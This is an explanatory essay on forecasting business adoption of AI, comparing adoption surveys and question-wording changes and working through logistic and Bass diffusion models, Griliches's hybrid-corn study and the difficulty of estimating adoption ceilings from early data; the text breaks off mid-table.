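# Forecasting AI adoption from its early adopters

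## What adoption means and how far AI has spread

Diffusion is the spread of a technology through a population over time. Researchers have studied it for about a century, in seed corn, medicines and school reforms. The practical question behind much of that work is what everyone else will do after a minority of people or firms has adopted something new and some of them have reported what they gained. Investors and finance ministries want to forecast the answer. Artificial intelligence is at that stage among businesses. In autumn 2026, about a quarter of American firms with employees told the Census Bureau that they had used it in the previous two weeks.

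An adopter is a person or firm that has taken up a technology, but the number of adopters depends on how much use counts as adoption. When the sociologists Bryce Ryan and Neal Gross studied hybrid corn in Iowa in the 1940s, they found that most farmers planted only part of their land with it in the first few years. A farmer with one trial field would be an adopter if any use counted, but not if adoption meant planting most of the land.

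The share of a population that has adopted a technology usually follows an S-curve over time, rising slowly at first, then faster, then flattening out. The level at which it flattens is the ceiling, the share of the population that will eventually adopt, which may be below 100%. Adoption grows fastest at the inflection point. The number of new adopters each month rises until then and falls afterward, though the total keeps rising.

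Everett Rogers, a rural sociologist whose 1962 book *Diffusion of Innovations* made the subject famous, divided adopters into five groups. Innovators are the first 2.5% to adopt, early adopters the next 13.5%, the early majority the next 34%, the late majority the 34% after that, and laggards the last 16%. These percentages are a labelling convention, although many presentations treat them as a finding about human nature. Rogers assumed that adoption dates follow a bell curve, and he divided the curve at the average date, at one standard deviation on either side of it, and at two standard deviations before it. The percentages are therefore the same for every innovation.

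The labels also depend on the ceiling, the share of firms that will ever use the technology, because Rogers divided up only the people who eventually adopt. If 25% of firms use a technology and every firm eventually will, the newest users belong to the early majority. If the ceiling is 30%, five-sixths of the eventual users have already adopted it and only the laggards remain. Saying that AI has reached the early majority because 25% of firms use it therefore assumes that more than half of all firms will eventually use it. "Early adopters" also has a looser sense that is more useful for forecasting, which covers everyone who takes up a technology well before most of its eventual users.

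Forecasters make two extrapolations from early adopters, and often treat them as one. They use early uptake to predict how many more will adopt, and early gains to predict how much each new adopter will benefit. Both affect the total gain, so a forecaster could predict the number of adopters exactly and still be badly wrong about the total. Suppose all firms are the same size, and the quarter that use AI are each 4% more productive as a result. The whole economy is then 1% more productive. If every other firm adopts and gains as much, the total reaches 4%. If only half of the others ever adopt, and they gain half as much, it reaches 1.75%.

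AI's early users report small gains so far, which makes the gains harder to extrapolate than the number of users. In *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia. About 69% of the firms used AI, but nine in ten executives said it had made no difference to employment or productivity at their own firm over the past three years. They expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% on average over the next three.

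### One technology, several adoption rates

The main official count of US firms using AI comes from the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey (BTOS). According to the Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Methodology* (2026), it draws a sample of about 1.2 million businesses each year and splits them into six panels. Every two weeks it contacts one panel of about 200,000 businesses, so it contacts each firm once every twelve weeks. The sample covers firms with employees in most industries but excludes farming, government and private households.

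The survey is voluntary, and in the last four rounds of 2025 the Bureau received about 20,000 replies per round, roughly one for every ten businesses it wrote to. Its statisticians weight the replies to correct for uneven response by state, sector and firm size, but they can't correct for differences they don't observe. If firms that use AI are more willing than others to answer an online questionnaire, the published rate is too high, and the margin of error doesn't include this bias.

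*Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a Federal Reserve staff note, compares the BTOS with two other surveys from the same few weeks. The Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta questions business executives every month for the Survey of Business Uncertainty, and researchers question individuals for the Real-Time Population Survey.

| Survey | Who answers | What counts as use | Date | Rate |
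|---|---|---|---|---|
| BTOS | about 20,000 firms | AI in any business function, past two weeks | December 2025 | 18% of firms |
| Real-Time Population Survey | 5,000 to 6,000 individuals | generative AI for one's job | November 2025 | 41% of workers |
| Survey of Business Uncertainty | 1,032 executives | large language models | November 2025 | 54%, employment-weighted |
| Survey of Business Uncertainty | 1,032 executives | any of seven kinds of AI | November 2025 | 78%, employment-weighted |

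The two estimates, for the same country and season, put AI adoption at a fifth and nearly four-fifths of the economy. Allen attributes most of the gap to who is in the sample and what the percentage is a percentage of. An employment-weighted rate counts each firm in proportion to its number of workers. American firms with 250 or more employees make up 0.9% of firms but provide 56.2% of the jobs. If all of them used AI and no other firm did, the unweighted rate would be 0.9% and the employment-weighted rate 56.2%. The employment-weighted rate also doesn't measure how many workers use AI themselves. A company with 10,000 staff adds all 10,000 to the total even if only one marketing team uses AI, which is why Allen treats the 78% as an upper bound on access to AI tools at work.

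Weighting explains only part of the gap between the two surveys. The Census Bureau working paper *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) puts AI adoption in the BTOS at 18% of firms, or 32% weighted by employment, for November 2025 to January 2026. Weighting therefore closes 14 of the 60 points between 18% and 78%. In the executives' survey, the rate is still 69.4% when every firm in the sample counts equally. Most of the gap comes from something else, likely the questions and the people who answered them.

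The Atlanta Fed gave executives a list of seven technologies, including robotics and autonomous vehicles, and asked which their firms used. Counting only language models lowers the adoption rate from 78% to 54%. The Census Bureau asks a single yes-or-no question about AI in general, and Allen suspects that some respondents still take it to mean substantial use. A checklist probably also reminds respondents of uses they would overlook when answering one general question.

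Survey results also depend to some extent on who responds. Yotzov and colleagues argue that senior executives are best placed to know what their firm does. In the BTOS, 10 to 11% of respondents at the end of 2025 said they did not know whether their business used AI. Even if all of them worked at firms that did, the 18% adoption rate would rise only to about 29%. Executives have their own bias. Allen notes that senior leaders may now feel some pressure to present AI as an efficiency drive. Soon after ChatGPT appeared, by contrast, staff had reasons to keep quiet about using it because companies were worried about security.

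Measured adoption also depends on the period the question covers. A firm that used AI for its annual report in March and not since would count as a user if asked "do you use AI?" but not in a Census questionnaire in June, which covers only the previous two weeks. In the worker survey, 40.7% said they used generative AI for their job, 35.2% had done so at least once in the previous week, and 12% had done so every day that week.

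Ramp, a company that handles corporate spending, measures adoption by payment, counting a customer as an adopter in any month when it pays for an AI product. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) reports that 55.9% of Ramp's customers had adopted AI by this measure in September 2026, when the BTOS rate was about 24%. Idle subscriptions alone are unlikely to explain why the share paying for AI was more than double the share using it. More likely, firms on a modern spending platform are not typical firms. The index can also undercount adoption, because it leaves out employees on free tools and AI features inside other software, as the FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) points out.

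Benaich, an investor, also cites a 2026 global survey by the consulting firm McKinsey, in which nearly nine in ten respondents said their organization regularly used AI in at least one business function. But 36% of the respondents worked at organizations with revenue above $1 billion, so the figure is fair for large companies but doesn't represent businesses in general well.

None of these rates is wrong, but mixing them makes a forecast wrong. A forecast's ceiling is the largest share of a particular population that could adopt AI, and it can't exceed 100%. By the executives' figure for late 2025, adoption could grow by at most 22 percentage points, so nearly all further change would have to come from firms using AI more heavily. By the BTOS figure for the same months, it could grow by up to 82 points. A curve fitted to the BTOS data with a ceiling taken from McKinsey's respondents doesn't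 describe any actual population.

Government researchers telephoned 3,503 UK businesses between January and April 2026 for the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Artificial intelligence adoption research 2026* (2026). The share of businesses using AI had risen from 16% to 32% in a year, according to Ingham (2026) in *Nearly half of real estate businesses now use AI, government survey finds*.

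### The newest American figures

The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that overall AI use among firms ranged from 17% to 20% between December 2025 and early May 2026. Among firms with at least 250 employees, it was 37%. Use varied about as much by industry as by size. In the information sector, which includes software and publishing, 39.7% of firms used AI, compared with 33.9% in finance and insurance and around 14% in retail. The increase in use since December was statistically significant only for firms with 20 or more employees.

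Growth continued through the summer. *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a running tabulation of the Census releases by the consultant Kent Applied, puts the national rate at 17.3% in November 2025, 21.7% at the end of June and 24.6% in the survey covering the two weeks to October 4, 2026. In *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, the software developer Willison (2026) used the Bureau's spreadsheets to calculate rates by firm size for the same date, averaging six successive surveys, which covers every panel once. On average, 40.7% of firms with 250 or more employees used AI, compared with 33.5% of those with 100 to 249 and 27.9% of those with 50 to 99.

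Among firms with fewer than 50 employees, AI adoption varies little with size. Adoption rates in the four smallest size classes all fall between 21.1% and 23.8%, and the rate for firms with one to four employees (23.3%) is slightly higher than for firms with five to nineteen. More than half of American firms have fewer than five employees, so the headline rate largely reflects adoption among very small businesses.

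### Two changes of question

The BTOS figures since November 2025 are not directly comparable with earlier ones because the Bureau changed its question. It used to ask whether a business had used AI "in producing goods or services", a phrase it chose to capture serious use and exclude tasks like drafting emails. From the round that began on November 17, 2025, it asked about AI "in any of its business functions", which includes marketing, personnel, accounts and drafting emails.

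*AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) recounts that the measured adoption rate rose from 3.7% in September 2023 to about 10% in late 2025 under the survey question's old wording. Under the new wording it was immediately above 17%, so the change in wording added more to the measured rate than two years of diffusion had. A government shutdown made it even harder to compare the two series, because the Bureau collected no data from October 1 to November 13, 2025, and three rounds are missing just before the new question appears.

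The broader wording nearly doubled the adoption rate, but multiplying all the figures from before November 2025 by 1.8 would not make them comparable with later ones, because the jump differed between kinds of firm. Allen found that it raised the rate in professional services by 47%, from about 23% to 33%, and in manufacturing by 159%, from under 5% to about 12%. The smallest firms were among the heaviest users under the old question, but they no longer stand out much under the new one. A single multiplier would get nearly every subgroup wrong and give a false picture of which firms adopted AI first.

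Joining the two series without adjustment is even worse. For the largest firms, the old series ended at about 12% in September 2025, after a dip that summer, and the new one stood at about 30% by February 2026. A single line through both would show a slump and then a surge, though the firms' actual adoption changed less sharply.

The second change followed Executive Order 14434. Since the round that began on October 19, 2026, the questionnaire has asked whether the business used "Super Intelligence or SI", with a note that this was formerly called artificial intelligence. The examples also changed, from mostly techniques, such as machine learning and voice recognition, to tasks (customer service, forecasting, pricing and coding), and that may matter more than the new name. A shop owner who has never knowingly used machine learning may well recognize a pricing tool and say yes. Another may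 use AI software but say no because it doesn't seem like "Super Intelligence".

The national rate has barely changed so far under the new wording. Kent Applied puts it at 24.6% in the last round under the old name, then 24.2% and 25.0%. The rate in health care and social assistance fell three points at the changeover, from 27.6% to 24.6%, but it also fell three points in early February, when the question had not changed. Two rounds are too few to tell whether the new wording had an effect. Kent Applied breaks its chart at October 2026, which is right for now, but this leaves anyone who wants an official series under one wording with 24 readings over eleven months.

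## The case for projecting the early curve forward

Twenty-four readings alone would be a thin basis for a forecast, but those who project adoption curves argue that they can also draw on the record of earlier technologies. Hybrid seed, farm machinery, new drugs and color television all spread along roughly the same S-shape, so forecasters don't need to learn the shape from the AI data. They only need the data to estimate the few numbers that distinguish one S-curve from another, and past technologies show which values are plausible.

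The marketing scholars Mahajan, Muller and Bass make this case most boldly in *Diffusion of New Products* (1995). They call the standard model of diffusion an "empirical generalization", meaning a pattern that has recurred across products, services and countries. They are not neutral, since Bass developed the model, but the tradition behind it is older than marketing science and began with research on farms.

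### Corn

Hybrid corn is seed bred by crossing inbred lines, and it yields 15 to 20% more than the open-pollinated corn it replaced. The economist Zvi Griliches, in *Hybrid Corn* (1957), wanted to know why Iowa farmers had switched to it within about five years, while farmers in Alabama started a decade later and took twice as long. He had the share of corn acreage under hybrids for each state and year. He first tried to explain each year's change by that year's corn price, seed price and so on, but the upward trend was so strong that prices had nothing left to explain. So he treated each figure as a point on a path toward a new resting level, and summarized the path with a logistic curve:

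$$P(t)=\frac{L}{1+e^{-(a+bt)}}$$

Here *P* is the share of acreage under hybrids, *L* is the ceiling, *b* is the speed, and *a* slides the curve along the calendar. The growth rate at any moment is

$$\frac{dP}{dt}=bP\left(1-\frac{P}{L}\right)$$

When *P* is small the bracket is close to 1, and adoption grows by a steady proportion each year. As *P* nears the ceiling the bracket shrinks to nothing and so does growth. Growth is fastest at exactly half the ceiling. Rearranging the first equation gives

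$$\ln\frac{P}{L-P}=a+bt$$

On this scale the whole S-curve becomes a straight line, which makes projection tempting. Anyone who knows the ceiling and has a few early points can draw a line through them and extend it. In Iowa the ceiling was 100%. Hybrids covered 6% of the corn acreage in 1935, so the logarithm was ln(0.06/0.94), or −2.75. Griliches estimated Iowa's slope at 1.02 a year. Five years at that slope bring the logarithm to 2.35, or 91% of the acreage. The actual figure for 1940 was 90%.

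The straight-line projection fits this well partly because Griliches estimated the slope from the whole period, while a forecaster in 1936 would have had one or two points. He also chose each ceiling by eye, plotting the data on logistic graph paper and trying different ceilings until the points lined up. This is easy once a curve has flattened and much harder before. Still, the curve fitted closely in nearly all of the 31 states and 132 smaller districts he studied, so three numbers per state summarized a large table of annual figures.

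| State | Reached 10% of its ceiling | Speed (*b*) | Years from 10% to 90% of ceiling | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iowa | 1936 | 1.02 | 4.3 | 100% |
| Wisconsin | 1936 | 0.69 | 6.4 | 91% |
| Kentucky | 1940 | 0.59 | 7.4 | 90% |
| Texas | 1944 | 0.55 | 8.0 | 78% |
| Louisiana | 1945 | 0.45 | 9.8 | 53% |
| Alabama | 1948 | 0.51 | 8.6 | 80% |

A curve fitted to past adoption can be used for forecasting if its parameters depend on things a forecaster can measure in advance, and Griliches found that they did. Seed companies went first to the areas where corn was densest, because selling there was cheapest, which explains much of the difference in when adoption began. Farmers switched to hybrids faster where they had more to gain. Two rough measures of that gain, acres of corn per farm and yield before hybrids arrived, account for about two-thirds of the variation in speed between states.

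The same two measures account for 71% of the variation in ceilings between states. Where the average profit from switching was high, no farmer lost money by switching and the ceiling was close to 100%. Where it was low, some farmers would have lost money and never switched. Many southern farmers grew corn only for their households and a few animals, and had no use for a bigger crop. Across the smaller districts, the two measures account for only 39% of the variation, even with a measure of each farm's capital added. But someone who knew a state's yields and farm sizes could have made a fair guess at its curve before farmers there began planting hybrid seed.

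*Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation* (Griliches, 1960), a plainer account written for *Science*, showed the same S-shape in the numbers of combines, corn pickers, balers and forage harvesters on American farms, and pointed to similar patterns in doctors' use of new drugs. Estimates for Kansas put the return on the extra cost of hybrid seed at 300 to 1,000%, so ordinary price swings hardly mattered to farmers' decision to buy it. Griliches thought the approach might carry over to tractors and fertilizer, but warned that the particular numbers would not.

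He also noticed that large areas are a problem because a state's curve is the sum of its districts' curves, and a sum of logistic curves is not usually logistic. Combining districts that start at different times and move at different rates produces one slow curve. In Missouri, the three northern districts had speeds of 1.15 or more, but the speed for the whole state was 0.57, lower than in eight of its nine districts. A national figure for AI use combines software publishers with corner shops in the same way, so it probably makes adoption look slower than it is within most industries.

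### Firms that copy one another

Griliches had fitted the logistic curve because it was simple and it worked. The economist Edwin Mansfield, in *Technical Change and the Rate of Imitation* (1961), derived it from an assumption about how firms behave. His data covered twelve important innovations, including the continuous mining machine and the wide strip mill, in the coal, steel, brewing and railroad industries.

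Metcalfe, in *Ed Mansfield and the Diffusion of Innovation*, sets out the reasoning. Mansfield looked at the firms that had not yet adopted at the start of a period and asked what fraction of them would do so before it ended. He assumed that the fraction depends on how many firms have adopted already, on how profitable the innovation is and on how much capital it takes. He didn't know the exact form of this relationship, so he approximated it by its leading terms and set a starting condition. If *F* is the share of eventual adopters who have adopted so far, the result is

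$$\frac{dF}{dt}=\varphi F(1-F)$$

where *φ* (phi) is higher for innovations that are more profitable or cheaper to install. This is Griliches's equation again, with the ceiling set to 1. The term *F* is there because every adopter is an example to the rest, and the term 1 − *F* because only holdouts can still adopt.

It took five to ten years on average, with wide variation, for half the major firms in an industry to adopt an innovation. Differences in profitability and capital cost account for about nine-tenths of the differences in speed. That is an impressive fit, but with only twelve innovations, a couple of variables can fit well by chance. In a later review, *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation*, Mansfield reported that studies of other industries and countries had found similar results, and he judged such models useful for technological forecasting.

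Mansfield's result is more useful to a forecaster than Griliches's because it compares different technologies. The corn study shows that the spread of hybrids in Iowa can help predict their spread in Texas. If Mansfield is right, the spread of strip mills and diesel locomotives can help predict the spread of a machine that no firm has bought yet, given its price and likely return.

### The Bass model

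In Mansfield's equation, if nobody has adopted, *F* is zero, so growth is zero and adoption never starts. Griliches had run into the same problem with the logistic curve, which has no starting point, so he dated each state's start from when it reached 10% of its ceiling. Frank Bass (1969), a marketing scholar at Purdue University, solved the problem by adding a constant.

Let *m* be the number of people or firms that will eventually adopt. *F(t)* is the share of those *m* who have adopted by time *t*, and *f(t)* is the rate at which *F* is rising. Now take only the eventual adopters who are still holding out, a share 1 − *F(t)*. Bass assumed that their chance of adopting at this moment is

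$$\frac{f(t)}{1-F(t)}=p+qF(t)$$

The coefficient of innovation, *p*, is the part of a holdout's chance of adopting in a given year that doesn't depend on what anyone else has done. The coefficient of imitation, *q*, measures how much that chance rises as others adopt. With *p* at 0.03 and *q* at 0.38 a year, a holdout adopts at a rate of 3% a year at launch, 22% when half the eventual adopters have adopted, and close to 41% when nearly all of them have. *Too Human to Model* (Zeng, Brown and Rounsevell, 2025) restates this as a rule for simulated people. Each year a person may adopt because of advertising and the media, with probability *p*, or because of acquaintances, with probability *q* times the share of them who have already adopted.

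Multiplying both sides by 1 − *F* gives the growth equation:

$$\frac{dF}{dt}=(p+qF)(1-F)$$

With *p* at zero this is Mansfield's logistic. With *q* at zero there is no S at all, and adoption is fastest on the first day and slows from then on. To solve the general case, put everything containing *F* on one side and split the fraction in two:

$$\frac{1}{p+q}\left(\frac{q}{p+qF}+\frac{1}{1-F}\right)dF=dt$$

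Each piece integrates to a logarithm. Since nobody has adopted at launch, *F(0)* = 0, and the integral comes out as

$$\frac{p+qF}{p(1-F)}=e^{(p+q)t}$$

Solving for *F* gives the curve itself:

$$F(t)=\frac{p\left(e^{(p+q)t}-1\right)}{q+p\,e^{(p+q)t}}$$

The number of adopters at any date is *m* times this.

The date of the peak follows from the growth equation. Multiplied out, it reads *p* + (*q* − *p*)*F* − *qF*², which is a parabola in *F* and is highest when

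$$F^*=\frac{q-p}{2q}$$

Putting that value into the curve gives the time of the peak:

$$t^*=\frac{\ln(q/p)}{p+q}$$

At the peak, *m*(*p* + *q*)²/4*q* people adopt per year. *Product Adoption and Diffusion*, a set of online notes on marketing research, describes predicting the timing and height of this peak as a good use of the model. Sales peak after launch only if *q* is larger than *p*. Otherwise they are highest at launch and fall from then on, a pattern that *The Bass Model* (Lilien, Rangaswamy and De Bruyn, 2007) associates with blockbuster films.

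### A worked example

To use the model early, a forecaster needs typical values of *p* and *q*. Sultan, Farley and Lehmann (1990), in *A Meta-analysis of Applications of Diffusion Models*, collected 213 applications from 15 articles. The averages are about 0.03 for *p* and 0.38 for *q*, with time in years. Several researchers had worked on the same data, so the applications cover fewer than 213 products, but these averages have become the usual starting point.

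With those values, *q*/*p* is 12.7, its logarithm is 2.54, and *p* + *q* is 0.41. New adoptions peak 2.54/0.41, or about 6.2 years, after launch. By then, 0.35/0.76, or 46%, of eventual adopters have adopted, and new adopters are arriving at a rate of 11% of the eventual total per year.

None of this involved the ceiling, *m*, which scales the whole curve up or down without changing its timing. The table shows this for three ceilings.

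| Years since launch | Ceiling 30% of firms | Ceiling 60% | Ceiling 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 2% | 4% |
| 3 | 5% | 9% | 15% |
| 6.2 (peak) | 14% | 28% | 46% |
| 10 | 24% | 49% | 81% |
| 15 | 29% | 58% | 97% |

A forecaster who trusts the borrowed *p* and *q* can also use early adoption to estimate the ceiling. Suppose 9% of firms have adopted after three years. In the model, 15% of eventual adopters have adopted by then, so the ceiling is 9%/0.15, or 60% of firms. The forecaster now has a complete forecast, including the year in which growth will start to slow, from one early reading and the average of past products. Its accuracy depends on how closely the new product resembles the old ones.

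With several years of data a forecaster can estimate all three numbers directly. Write *Y* for cumulative adopters, which is *mF*, and *S* for new adopters per year. The growth equation becomes

$$S=pm+(q-p)Y-\frac{q}{m}Y^2$$

New adopters are thus a quadratic function of the total so far, and an ordinary regression of *S* on *Y* and *Y*² supplies three coefficients, *S* = *A* + *BY* + *CY*². The ceiling is then

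$$m=\frac{-B-\sqrt{B^2-4AC}}{2C}$$

and *p* is *A*/*m* and *q* is −*Cm*. If the regression gives *A* = 1.8, *B* = 0.35 and *C* = −0.00633, with *Y* in percent of all firms, the square root is 0.41 and *m* works out at 60%. The other two come back as 0.03 and 0.38.

The method doesn't need to know when the product was launched, which helps with a technology like AI that has no agreed launch date. In their guide to using the model, Lilien and colleagues ask for at least four observations. They recommend estimating the ceiling, *m*, from another source, such as a survey of long-term purchase intentions, and using the sales data only for *p* and *q*. Early sales data contain little information about the ceiling because it shows up mainly in the *Y*² term, which is tiny while *Y* is small. Estimates of the ceiling from short series are also biased.

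### Forecasts that worked

Bass tested the model on the sales histories of eleven consumer durables and reported good predictions of the size and timing of the sales peak. Those histories were already known, so the test shows that the equation can describe a finished curve, which is easier than forecasting an unfinished one.

Bass's 1969 paper also includes a long-range forecast for color television, made before the outcome was known. The industry had recently had to cut its own forecasts. Frank Ward, in *The Color Television Industry* (1966), expected manufacturers to produce 4.5 to 4.7 million sets that year, 80% more than in 1965. He projected sales of 6.5 to 7 million for 1967, with further rises possible as smaller and cheaper sets arrived. Manufacturers were counting on more than 7 million. Time's *Color TV* reported that they cut their estimates by a million sets during 1967. In September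 1968, the trade magazine Mart (1968) expected sales of 6 million for that year, still below Ward's projection for 1967.

Ward knew that demand tends to spread rapidly in the early stages. A Bass curve for a successful product also includes a date after which sales to new buyers fall, and manufacturers badly need that date when deciding how many factories to build. The episode is therefore a good argument for using a curve that allows for this decline, though a weaker one for Bass's 1969 model in particular, because people in the trade blamed tight money and the price of the sets, and the model includes neither. When Philco-Ford offered a set for $299, its first-half sales rose 65%.

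Satellite television was a harder test because there were no sales to fit. In 1992 Bass and several colleagues forecast five years of subscriptions for DirecTV, which started signing up customers in 1994. *DIRECTV*, their 2001 paper, describes how they estimated *p*, *q* and *m* partly from a survey of potential customers' intentions and partly from the history of comparable products, which they call "guessing by analogy". They compared the forecast with actual subscriptions from 1994 to 1999 and found it "quite good". They were judging their own forecast, and "quite good" isn't an error rate, but a forecast made two years before the first sale and still usable in 1999 is a success.

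*The Bass Model In Action*, a short account drawn from an article by Christophe Van den Bulte, adds two more cases. In the mid-1980s the electronics company RCA used a modified Bass model to forecast sales of music CDs from sales of CD players, and the forecast proved quite accurate. In 1980 the US Department of Energy surveyed home builders to get starting values for solar batteries. It concluded that the technology was too unreliable to produce satisfied users who would recommend it, and postponed the rollout until it improved. This may have been the most useful of the forecasts, but nobody can check it because the department changed its plans in response.

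A handful of successes show that the method can work with little or no sales data, provided the forecaster has a good source for the parameters. We can't tell from them how often it works, because companies have little reason to publicize forecasts that failed.

### Borrowing a curve from another product

When a product is too new to have its own values for those parameters, forecasters can work by analogy. They take *p* and *q* from an earlier product that resembles the new one, estimate *m* from a survey or a count of potential users, and put all three into the Bass equation. *Forecasting the Diffusion of an Innovation Prior to Launch* shows how much the forecast depends on the choice of *p* and *q* by plotting curves for four pairs of values, all within the range of real products. For each pair, the closed form above gives the date of the peak and the share of eventual adopters reached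 after ten periods.

| *p* | *q* | Peak after | Adopted after 10 periods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0.40 | 6.0 periods | 84% |
| 0.03 | 0.20 | 8.2 periods | 54% |
| 0.005 | 0.40 | 10.8 periods | 41% |
| 0.005 | 0.20 | 18.0 periods | 14% |

The choice matters just as much when a forecaster uses the borrowed values to estimate the ceiling. In the earlier example, 9% of firms had adopted after three years. With *p* at 0.03, that implies a ceiling of 60%. If *q* stays the same, lowering *p* to 0.02 raises the ceiling to 87%, and lowering it to 0.01 raises it to 167% of all firms, which is impossible. A forecaster can reject an analogy that gives an impossible ceiling, but can't use the arithmetic to choose between 60% and 87%.

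The hard part of forecasting by analogy is choosing the comparison, and researchers have found some rules that help. Kohli, Lehmann and Pae (1999), in *Extent and Impact of Incubation Time in New Product Diffusion*, measured how long consumer durables spent between development and launch. Products with a longer wait had a lower *p* and took longer to reach peak sales, and taking the wait into account significantly improved forecasts made early in a product's life. *Modeling Multinational Diffusion Patterns*, a 1989 paper, relates a country's propensities to innovate and to imitate to features that affect how its people communicate, so that a forecaster can predict the curve for a country where the product isn't yet on sale. Griliches did something similar with corn districts.

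Sultan and colleagues start with the average from past products and combine it with the estimate from the new product's data, weighting each by its precision. Suppose past products suggest a *q* of 0.38, give or take 0.1, and the first few years of a new product suggest 0.60, give or take 0.2. The past estimate has half the margin of error, so it gets four times the weight, and the combined figure is 0.42. As more data come in, the new product's own estimate becomes more precise and eventually outweighs the past average. This is probably the most defensible way to forecast from an early curve.

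No weighting can remove the bias toward success in these forecasts, because only products that succeeded have long enough histories to serve as analogies. Lilien and colleagues point out that forecasts based on them will look favorable for any new product, and that little is known about the sales patterns of innovations that failed. They recommend including the chance of failure in the forecast. AI has already passed the stage at which most failures drop out, since a quarter of American firms use it. But a technology can also succeed and level off at modest adoption, and a forecaster who uses only refrigerators and televisions as analogies will tend to overlook that.

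### What the method assumes

Four things that the equations hold constant often change. The most important is the ceiling, the number of eventual adopters, which both the logistic and the basic Bass model treat as fixed from the first day. Griliches thought a constant ceiling was good enough for most corn areas, but wrote that the true level was "not unique or constant" and would rise with better hybrids or better markets for corn. In 1957 he put the ceiling at 53% in Louisiana and 60% in Mississippi, but three years later he expected the South to settle at about 70 to 80%.

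The model also assumes that the product stays the same, but breeders kept replacing their corn hybrids with better ones. Metcalfe argues that what spreads is usually a series of improvements, many of which come from suppliers and users learning as adoption proceeds. These improvements change the speed and ceiling of adoption along the way, so the resulting curve need not be logistic even if the process at each moment is. Looking back on the corn study, Griliches described time in his logistic as "essentially exogenous", meaning that adoption rises as the years pass but the equation includes no reason why one year should differ from another.

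Bass built the model for first purchases of durable goods, so it leaves out replacements and second sets. Applied to a business technology, it also leaves out how much a firm uses what it has adopted. Metcalfe reports a study by Mansfield of 30 randomly chosen railroads, over 70% of which took more than eight years to switch fully to diesel locomotives. A tally of first purchases would include such a railroad as an adopter for that whole period and would not show the steam engines it was still running.

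The model also assumes that nobody drops out, but farmers sometimes went back to older seed, and firms cancel subscriptions. Mary Knudson's *Incorporating Technological Change in Diffusion Models* (1991) compared the standard logistic with a version that allows for a moving ceiling, a changing technology and farmers who give it up. The second version better fit the spread of semi-dwarf wheat in the United States. For AI, the dropout assumption causes a problem before any forecasting begins, because the regression requires the cumulative number of firms that have ever adopted, and the Census rate covers only the past two weeks. A one-point rise in that rate could mean that 3% of firms started using AI and 2% stopped.

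## The case that early data cannot show where the curve will end

Even if the ceiling never moved, a forecaster with only early data would have trouble estimating it. To see why, take the growth equation of the logistic curve and divide both sides by current adoption, *y*. The left side becomes the proportional growth rate, the pace at which the adopters are multiplying:

$$\frac{1}{y}\frac{dy}{dt}=k\left(1-\frac{y}{L}\right)$$

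Here *k* is the speed, which Griliches called *b*, and *L* is the ceiling. The ceiling affects the proportional growth rate only through the fraction *y*/*L*, which is tiny at first. When adoption reaches a tenth of the ceiling, that rate is only 10% below its starting value, and a forecaster has to measure that drop to estimate the ceiling.

If *g* is the measured growth rate, solving for the ceiling gives

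$$L=\frac{y}{1-g/k}$$

Suppose 5% of firms have adopted, the speed *k* is 0.8 a year and measured growth is 0.72. The ceiling is then 5%/(1 − 0.72/0.8), or 50%. If growth is really 0.76, the ceiling is 100%, and if it is 0.68, the ceiling is 33%. A survey that reads 5.2% when the truth is 5.0% shifts a year's measured growth by 0.04, enough to cause either error. The forecaster doesn't know *k* either, and has to estimate it from earlier and smaller readings.

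The table shows two logistic curves with the same speed, 0.8 a year. One has a ceiling of 30% and reaches its midpoint in year 5.0. The other has a ceiling of 90% and reaches its midpoint in year 6.37.

| Year | Ceiling 30% | Ceiling 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| 2 | 2.5% | 2.6% |
| 3 | 5.0% | 5.7% |
| 4 | 9.3% | 11.8% |
| 5 | 15.0% | 22.5% |
| 7 | 25% | 56% |

In year 3 the curves are 0.7 points apart. The BTOS rate moved by as much as 0.8 points from one round to the next in autumn 2026, so ordinary variation can hide that gap. In year 7 one technology has nearly finished spreading, while the other is still close to its fastest growth.

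*Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) argues that, for S-curves in general, early data contain plenty of information about the growth rate and almost none about the ceiling, while the reverse is true after the inflection point. *Parameter estimation and uncertainty quantification using information geometry* (2021) reports the same result in a test on artificial logistic data, where readings from only the early and middle parts of the curve left an extremely wide range of plausible ceilings.

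With perfect data a logistic curve does give up its ceiling, since three exact readings fix its three parameters. But this works only if the true curve is logistic, and nobody can check that in advance. Sandberg and colleagues replace the bracket in the growth equation with a general damping term, *H*(*y*), and try this one:

$$H(y)=\min\left(1,\;2-\frac{2y}{L}\right)$$

With this term, adoption grows exponentially, with no damping, until it reaches half the ceiling. Curves with ceilings of 20% and 100% are then identical up to 10%, so even with infinitely many exact readings below that level, no one could tell them apart. A logistic curve fitted to those readings would still produce a ceiling, because the formula contains one. Sandberg and colleagues call the result "spurious certainty".

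Their argument applies especially to early adopters, because if the first users differ from everyone else, early data describe only the first users. In one of their simulations, an infection spreads through a population split into groups of 10% and 90%. Two quite different settings for immunity and incubation in the groups produced the same case counts for 18 days, and then the counts diverged sharply. AI adoption is similarly split. According to the *Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025), from the AI developer Anthropic, one in four firms in the information sector used AI in August 2025, roughly ten times the rate in accommodation and food services. Software firms' use of AI in 2024 is therefore weak evidence of how many hotels will ever use it.

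Fits to early data also tend to put the ceiling too low. They usually place the inflection point close to the present, which puts the ceiling at about twice the current level. Forecasters have been predicting an imminent peak in world oil production since 1956, but production has kept rising. A paper published in July 2020 forecast a worldwide total of 14.12 million Covid-19 infections, and by September 2021 there had been at least ten times as many.

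### Three ceilings for the same AI figures

The Anthropic report also gives two readings from the BTOS under its old wording, 3.7% of firms in fall 2023 and 9.7% in early August 2025. A logistic with any ceiling above 9.7% can pass exactly through both. Taking the gap between the readings as 1.9 years gives these curves:

| Ceiling | Speed (*k*) | Midpoint | Forecast for August 2026 | Forecast for August 2030 |
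|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.75 | September 2025 | 13% | 20% |
| 40% | 0.60 | mid-2027 | 15% | 35% |
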